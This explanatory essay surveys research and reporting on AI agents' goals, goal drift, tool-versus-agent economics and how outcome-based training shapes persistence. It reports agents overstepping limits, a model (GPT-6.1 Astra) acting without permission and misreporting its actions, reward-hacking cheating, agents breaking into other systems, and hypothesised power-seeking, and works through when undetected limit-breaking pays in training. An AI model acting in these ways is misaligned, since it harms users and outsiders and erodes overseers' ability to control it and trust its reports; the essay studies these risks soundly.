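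The ant project is best understood as a subgoal under a very open assigned goal. The prompt called each agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that then picks ants is in much the same position as the cloud agent that must think of a new saving every Monday. The project still looks like a goal in several respects, since it lasted for most of the run, organized the steps and changed in response to problems.

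The choice of topic reveals something about the model, since every agent got the same prompt. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing, not to self-awareness. The stability of these patterns is somewhat less impressive because Szeider set the randomness of the models' output low, which makes repeated runs more alike.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. The agents had few means of prolonging their sessions, but they could easily have asked the operator for new tools. The o3 agent with the ant project had an obvious use for the ability to run code but never requested it. This is only modest evidence against the idea that any project leads an agent to seek more power, because a tendency with a 15% chance of appearing in each run would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 18 runs.

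### Goal drift at a simulated fund

The simulated fund comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent buys and sells stocks, and its instructions tell it either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals, so the agent's trades show which one it is pursuing. Menon and colleagues later used a simple score for drift at step t,

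GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in the other stocks, and T is the total budget. If the agent invests everything, the score is just the misinvested share. With 75% in the right stocks and 25% in the wrong ones, it is 0.25.

In one experiment, Arike and colleagues sent the agents news and emails that favored the other goal without ordering them to adopt it. All four models drifted, as measured by a slightly different score with the same range. Agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent more forcefully that it had one goal and should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

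The difference between the two directions might reflect a preference for protecting the environment that the models learned in training, though Arike and colleagues point out that the messages also differed. They found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers deliberately train models to value. Some of this drift may therefore be the model replacing one assigned goal, the fund's, with another, the developer's.

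Another experiment tested whether a subgoal could replace the final goal. The agent's final goal was to minimize emissions, but its instructions told it to make money first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund was large enough, sell the dirty stocks and buy cleaner ones. This resembles Sloman's case of a subgoal that someone comes to value for its own sake, except that the agent's instructions still stated the reason for the subgoal.

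All the models drifted more after they had spent longer making money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64, by which time it had processed over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A cloud agent with the same weakness might stop shutting down machines when the manager told it to, but never restart those it had already shut down.

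Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original instruction was so far back in the text. When they replaced the money-making phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced the agent's own past messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these messages. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their past behavior even when the pattern is nonsense, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

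When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal or a mixture of goals in most of its runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one. The drifting agents' descriptions of their goals had shifted along with their trades. For a manager who wants to predict what her agent will do next, that may be enough to treat the drift as an objective, even if copying a pattern seems too mechanical to count as one.

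### Drift that passes from one model to another

Newer models drift much less in this way. Menon and colleagues tested models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that were instructed to maximize profit. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps of pressure.

GPT-4o mini then ran the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and a newer model received its record and ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, mostly continued the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini and Sonnet usually recognized the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

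Some of the apparent drift may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini didn't recover fully until its instructions explicitly stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A firm that upgrades its model but keeps the old notes could end up with a new agent that copies its predecessor's mistakes and isn't sure whether to undo them.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to prioritize by medical need instead. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

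The emergency room also shows that resisting drift can be harmful. Most of the newer models kept prioritizing insured patients while simulated patients died. Some may have suspected they were being tested, as a few transcripts show. Even so, an agent that keeps a bad goal under pressure from everyone around it is not reassuring, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

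### Whether longer runs fail more randomly

Simulated trading shows whether an agent abandons one goal for another, but agents also fail in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure dominates as models work for longer. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

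Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose next month's cloud bill will be $38,000. An agent that always predicts $40,000 has bias but no variance. If it instead predicts $36,000, $38,000 and $40,000 equally often, its average is right and all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

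On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, this share rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent. The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

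Attempts at the same question may also be inconsistent because of the question itself. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can reach more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, we can learn little about the models from the inconsistency.

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes how the paper measures incoherence. Under that measure, a model that is almost never wrong can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects to the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, because in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the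 results mean for alignment.

The same reply distinguished consistency across attempts from consistency within one attempt, and only the second shows whether a run has an objective. If 30 cloud agents each fixed on a different wrong target and pursued it all month, their errors would look random across the 30 runs, even though each agent was consistent within its own run. Drift could produce this result, so high error-incoherence doesn't rule out drift.

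The finding is stronger evidence against trained-in objectives. All copies of a model share these, so they should push errors in the same direction and show up as bias. But bias can grow even as variance's share of the error rises. If bias² goes from 1 to 2 on longer tasks while variance goes from 1 to 6, variance's share rises from 50% to 75%. The tasks also had clear right answers and, in Hägele and colleagues' view, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, so an agent with a trained-in objective might have had no reason to reveal it.

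### Telling the record from the model

The experiments suggest that models mostly keep the goals people assign them during a long run, and that better models do so more reliably. A long run can also create unassigned objectives through drift and expose leanings that training left in the model. None of these experiments shows an agent adopting a final goal through its own reflection.

The manager can tell whether odd behavior comes from drift or from a trained-in objective by changing one part of the agent at a time. If she gives the agent's record to a different model and the behavior continues, it comes from the record. If she keeps the model but clears the record and the behavior returns, it probably comes from the model. Menon and colleagues ran the first test when they gave GPT-4o mini's trades to newer models. Szeider's repeated runs amount to the second, since Opus 4.1 started each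 run with an empty database and turned to philosophy every time.

The two causes can also mix. After his main experiment, Szeider gave each model the histories of all the others and asked it to rate its own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 with its own histories, but an average of 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5's average rose only from 1 to 3.7 with the same Claude histories. The histories influenced what both models reported about themselves, but by different amounts.

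The manager's response should depend on the cause. Deleting the notes and restarting the agent should end an objective that exists only in the notes, but not one that came from training. Deletion is harder when agents share what they write. If a thousand cloud agents kept their notes in one place, a single bad entry could redirect many of them, and clearing one agent's notes would do little good if it could read the same entry again. Inherited drift may partly explain why the agents at OpenAI took on one another's goals.

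## How commercial demand for autonomy changes training

Training depends partly on what customers will pay for. If firms want agents that work through the night without asking, developers have a reason to train models for that kind of work. The training might also make the models more inclined to pursue goals, in which case demand for autonomy would change the agents' goals as well as their permissions. Clearing an agent's notes would not undo this change, because it leaves the model as it was.

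This proposed chain has four links:

1. Customers pay for agents that need fewer interventions.
2. To supply them, developers train models on long tasks and score each attempt by its outcome.
3. Such training rewards persistence and setting subgoals.
4. The resulting dispositions carry over to other tasks.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, gives a short version of the same idea. It says that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Both claims may be right, but each needs its own evidence. If only the first were true, companies would meet demand by giving agents more permissions, without making any model more goal-directed.

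### Why buyers might prefer agents to tools

People argued about the first link long before companies sold language-model agents. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent might do the same calculation to find the best action, but the tool reports the result while the agent carries it out. A tool version of the cloud agent would give the finance manager a list of idle machines and let her stop them herself.

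The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools. One of his arguments is that when engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a larger share of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

The same arithmetic applies to the cloud agent. Say the agent takes 60 seconds to find a machine to stop, and the manager takes another 60 to approve. Dropping the approval makes the process twice as fast. If a better model needs only 6 seconds, dropping the approval cuts the total from 66 seconds to 6, which is 11 times as fast. The manager therefore has more to gain from letting the agent act without approval as the model improves, even if she trusts it no more.

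People can also introduce errors. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which humans team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the programs suggested, and from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other main argument is that agents learn more efficiently because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. He adds that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always behave like one by taking no outside action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) similarly connects action with learning, citing AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself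 and improved as its developers removed human input.

The argument about learning supports granting autonomy less strongly than the argument about speed does. Letting a model choose its own training examples doesn't give it permission to stop anyone's machines. AlphaZero also learned from an exact score and couldn't hurt anyone by losing a game. Gwern gives a good reason to let models learn by trial and error, but a firm could still limit the finished model to giving advice.

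A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, suggests that a tool's advice might push people towards agents. If the manager asks a tool for the best plan to cut the bill, the plan should make good use of everything she has. The AI system is one of her most capable resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this because it was the best plan, without wanting control, and the manager could still refuse.

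Competition could make it harder for firms to refuse autonomous agents. In a commentary in Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu contrasts AI systems that advise people with systems that act for them, and treats the direction as the technology industry's choice. He worries about a buyer whose agent has been trained never to compromise on price. An advisory system might recommend the same hard line, but a person would decide whether to take it, and most people don't have the nerve. Acemoglu thinks society would be worse off if every firm had such an agent, because negotiations would regularly come close to collapse. But the same hard line might make an agent attractive to a single firm, and its suppliers might then feel they needed one too.

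### Whether bounded services would be enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that the practical incentives for building general-purpose, self-directed agents are surprisingly weak. People value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. Drexler thinks that many task-focused systems, including systems that develop new ones, could together do everything people expect of a single superintelligent agent, so nobody would need to build the agent to get the benefits.

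Drexler accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand over some decisions to AI systems, such as those in missile defense and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they take effect over months or years and their quality matters more than their speed. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, so senior people can benefit from its judgment while keeping their authority.

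Gwern's arithmetic supports Drexler on this point. If the firm spends a month negotiating a three-year contract with its cloud provider, an hour of the manager's attention adds almost nothing to the delay. The demand for removing people should therefore be much stronger for quick, frequent decisions than for slow, rare ones. But thousands of quick decisions can amount to a strategy. An agent that decides every night which machines will run in the morning has a good deal of influence over how the firm's engineers work, even though nobody assigned it a strategic decision.

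Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raises a different difficulty for Drexler, which is that a set of services can add up to an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combination pursues higher earnings even though no single system does. Dividing the work this way lets people check it at points along the way, but Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those checks too, once the people doing them slow everything else down.

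Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that AI systems may not need to be agents. He notes that many valuable tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning based on a broad picture of the world. He also thinks people have a poor record when they argue that AI systems will need the same abilities humans use for a task. He still expects planning agents, mainly because they look useful for so many tasks, and says he would be substantially comforted to learn that other systems could do those tasks equally well.

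In line with Drexler's account, firms in 2026 mostly buy agents to do particular jobs. He counted agents among the services people would want, and opposed a single agent with its own goals about the world. But he expected the services to come from diverse, specialized components, whereas one general model now often does the planning for a coding agent, a billing agent and a research agent. If training changes that model's dispositions, the change can reach all of these products. Drexler also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

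### How much goal-directedness is worth buying

Even if buyers prefer agents, they may not want very strongly goal-directed ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes two things that writers on AI risk often call goal-directedness. A system that maximizes a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, takes any opportunity to raise that score, so it has a reason to control anything that might help. A "weak pseudo-agent" makes some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It might keep a house tidy for years without ever considering whether to take over the neighbors' house or improve its own design.

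Grace argues that economic pressure doesn't clearly favor maximizers. If they tend to cause harm whenever users describe a goal slightly wrongly, users have a reason to avoid them. She compares this to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects buyers to settle on systems that do much of what they want, with side effects mild enough to accept.

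That seems right about the extremes, but her robot is an easy case because houses don't change much. A cloud agent made of fixed rules would get stuck when the provider renamed its machine types. Chai and Railton's example is a driverless taxi, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way. The longer an agent works unattended, the more often it will meet something nobody planned for, and the more it will need to plan for itself. Demand for unattended runs should therefore push developers away from fixed rules, though not all the way to a maximizer.

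The risk argument doesn't require a maximizer either, only agents that pursue objectives on a large enough scale and with enough determination to make gaining power worthwhile. Grace is right that nobody knows whether market forces are strong enough to produce such agents. She also concedes that buyers will probably choose more goal-directedness than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

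### Adoption figures and time horizons

Firms are buying agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult, in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because "exploring" could mean very little and the respondents already built AI products.

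The flat earnings figure has two possible explanations. Agents may not yet be worth much, in which case demand could fall when budgets tighten and the first step in the chain would fail. Or firms may still be learning to use them, and may be buying now because they expect a benefit later. In both cases, developers would have a reason to train better agents, because they respond to what customers buy and hope for, not just to this year's accounts.

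Neither survey measures whether customers pay for fewer interventions. A firm might buy an agent for the quality of its code and not care how often it asks questions. Anthropic's finding that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often is more relevant, although those users also interrupt more.

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, although people often cite them as a measure of autonomy. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that length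 unreliable with its current tasks.

Capability is separate from the freedom a model is given, so one with a 16-hour horizon might still have to ask before every step. A 50% success rate is also far below what most firms would accept from an unsupervised agent. The horizons show that models have become much better at the kind of work people might want to delegate, which makes each approval a greater burden relative to the work. They don't establish how developers achieved this, or whether anyone has stopped requiring approval.

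### What outcome scores reward

A developer who wants a model to do long tasks could train it to imitate records of people doing them, but such records are scarce and can't teach the model to do better than the people in them. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring the outcome is attractive because it takes one check per attempt. A program can test whether the finished software works, whereas someone would have to read all 5,000 actions in an attempt to judge whether each was reasonable.

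There is good evidence that developers do this on a large scale. Both the training that OpenAI paused in August and its largest planned run were of this kind. This evidence doesn't establish that customer demand is the reason, because a company might want capable agents for its own research. Some of the progress on long tasks may also come from larger models or better scaffolds.

In Carlsmith's analogy, if people want tables and the only cheap way to make them is out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would happily pay the same for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the finance manager wants a lower bill and has never asked for a persistent agent. If training for persistence is the cheapest way to lower her bill, developers will still have a commercial incentive to do it.

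Whether outcome scores do reward persistence depends on what happens at an obstacle. Take a model in training that reaches a locked setting. If it stops, the task stays unfinished and it scores 0. If it tries a workaround, it finishes the task with probability s and scores 1. The workaround also breaks a limit with probability b, the grader notices a breach with probability d, and a noticed breach costs c points. On average, trying the workaround is worth

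s − b × d × c.

Let s be 0.5 and b be 0.3. With no penalty, a workaround is worth 0.5, so training makes workarounds more likely. If the grader notices every breach and deducts 2 points, the value falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and training favors stopping. If the grader notices only half the breaches, the value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and training favors workarounds again.

If forbidden workarounds carry a heavy penalty, a model that can't tell them from permitted ones would learn to give up at every obstacle, including those it was allowed to get around. A model that can tell them apart would score better by stopping only at real limits, and better still by breaking those limits only when the grader wouldn't notice.

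Developers could change these incentives by rewarding the model for asking permission, but a person or a program standing in for the user would have to answer during training. Without answers, the model learns that questions waste time, whereas the manager would want an agent that has just found the backups to ask first. The third link is therefore likely to hold when developers score only the outcome, and they can weaken it by also scoring other things.

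### Persistence and unintended objectives

Carlsmith notes that a system can plan like an agent when given a task and have no other ongoing objectives when it has no task. Market demand for models that persist in their assigned tasks is therefore not enough by itself to produce goals that nobody assigned.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes one possible mechanism, "intrinsification". If having more power repeatedly goes along with completing its task and earning reward, an agent may come to seek power for its own sake. Unlike goal drift, this would happen in the model itself, during training. For example, if the cloud agent had nearly always done better in training after reserving spare machines, it might keep reserving them for tasks that didn't need any.

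This is a hypothesis that the 2023 overview presents as a possibility. It resembles the CoinRun result. A tester could look for it by giving an agent tasks where the usual resource is useless and checking whether the agent still collects it. If the agent stopped collecting the resource as soon as it had no use, the agent would be treating the resource as a subgoal.

Drexler gives a reason to expect the opposite, arguing that stronger optimization for a bounded task constrains a system more tightly because any effort it spends on something else lowers its score. He writes that well-optimized systems "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." For example, training that penalized the cloud agent for every machine it reserved would discourage it from keeping spares it didn't need.

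Drexler's argument works against objectives that take effort and earn no reward in training. It doesn't apply to objectives that do earn reward, such as the cheating that OpenAI's training reinforced before the July incident. The scoring rewarded cheating as part of the task, so more optimization would have produced more of it until somebody changed the scoring. The argument also depends on the task being bounded, and "keep the bill low" is less bounded than "translate this page".

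### Whether the dispositions carry over

Customers' tasks never exactly match those in training, so developers need some of what a model learns to carry over. An agent that kept trying after a failed test in training but gave up at the first error in a customer's system would be hard to sell. So if demand leads developers to train for persistence, it also gives them a reason to train persistence that extends to unfamiliar tasks.

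However, a model might carry over its skill at getting past obstacles but not a disregard for limits. The clearest evidence that dispositions can spread is the unauthorized communication in July, which OpenAI attributes to training in teamwork. If OpenAI is right, behavior it wanted in one setting appeared in another where it had forbidden it.

Other results suggest that training for long tasks does not inevitably make models disregard their instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays in scope better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI's tests did not find this. Newer models also resist goal drift better than older ones, even though they can do much longer tasks. Training can probably strengthen persistence and obedience together, with the balance between them depending on what developers reward.

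A direct test would train two copies of one model differently, one on short answers that people rate and the other on long tasks scored by outcome. The experimenters would then put both in the same scaffold with the same permissions and give them unfamiliar tasks with obstacles, only some of which they were allowed to get around. If the second copy got past more of the permitted obstacles, it would have carried over skill or persistence from its training. If it also broke more of the limits, and kept breaking them when this no longer helped its task, that would be much better evidence for the whole chain than the history of any commercial model, since companies change many things between releases.

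### GPT-6.1 Astra and the demand for restraint

Customers also want agents that do what they're told. A manager whose agent deleted the customer database to cut the bill would not renew her subscription. The market might therefore correct the tendencies it creates, by rewarding developers whose agents stay within the task they were given.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over this problem. The model fell short in the company's alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters report. It sometimes pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that it would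 not release the model, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The same model was better at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding laziness but got worse at staying within scope. The calculation above would produce this pattern if training rewarded finished tasks and caught too few breaches.

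Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the regression, so this shouldn't be treated as confirmation. The model may have learned to push ahead from outcome-based training, but an unrelated change could also have weakened its understanding of what it was allowed to do. And if GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in both respects, as OpenAI claims, the trade-off isn't fixed.

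The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a more capable agent because it doesn't stay in scope. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. But it is hard to know how much customers influenced the decision. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that broke into other organizations' systems, which gave it reasons to be careful regardless of what its customers would buy.

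Customers also may not demand restraint, because overstepping is harder to notice than laziness. A lazy agent annoys its user immediately because the work isn't done. An agent that oversteps may deliver excellent work, and the user will learn about the breach only if something breaks or the agent reports it. A tired manager who sees a bill of $38,000 and a tidy report is unlikely to ask how the agent achieved the result. GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, overstepping and misreporting its actions, are therefore worse in combination, since misreporting hides the evidence that would lead customers to complain.

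Some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as Grace's concession suggests. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't bought the agents that attacked it. A buyer who isn't harmed by such an attack has less reason to pay to prevent it, unless the law makes the buyer or the developer liable.

Customers also cannot reject a model for going out of scope if they never use it. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents with agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never intended to release. Market demand may have influenced how OpenAI trained these models, but only OpenAI could reject them, through its own controls.

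### Deployment, training or both

Commercial demand for autonomy affects both how companies deploy AI systems and how they train them, though the evidence for the effect on deployment is stronger. A standing instruction and a timer can keep an agent pursuing a goal for months without any change to its model.

Since 2023, training has given agents like AutoGPT much of the planning skill they lacked, and probably some of the persistence. Better models also make it more expensive to keep a person in the loop, as the 6-second shutdown showed. Customers who remove that person have more use for a model that can deal with obstacles alone, which gives developers more reason to train for that ability.

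It is hard to say what "training alone" would have produced, because training always involves particular tasks, scores and numbers of attempts, which developers choose with the model's intended use in mind. If a model becomes more persistent because its developer trained it on 100,000 office tasks, training is the immediate cause, but the developer would probably have picked different tasks if customers had wanted only translations. The experiment with two copies of a model could isolate the effect of one kind of training, but it couldn't show which kind companies would have chosen without the market.

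Some agency might have appeared even without commercial demand. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently sophisticated system trained only to predict text could learn to make and carry out plans internally, because planning is such a useful way to think. He gives this possibility less weight than the usefulness of agents. If it happened, a company that sold only advice could build a planner unintentionally, although its customers would have given the system far fewer means to act.

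Commercial demand has most clearly produced agents that pursue assigned goals more capably and with fewer people watching. That strengthens steps 1, 4 and 5 of the risk argument, but demand's contribution to step 2 is less certain. OpenAI's account of the July incident suggests that outcome-based training can leave a model with an aim nobody assigned. No one has shown that such an aim can last and grow to the scale that step 3 requires. Nothing in this chain leads to a model choosing its own final goal, which customers aren't asking for and outcome scores don't reward.

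Developers can still reward other behavior, such as stopping at a limit, asking a useful question, and truthfully reporting a failure. An agent trained this way would leave some jobs unfinished overnight, and the finance manager would find a question waiting for her in the morning. How willing developers are to train such agents will depend partly on whether customers like her see that question as a fault in the product.
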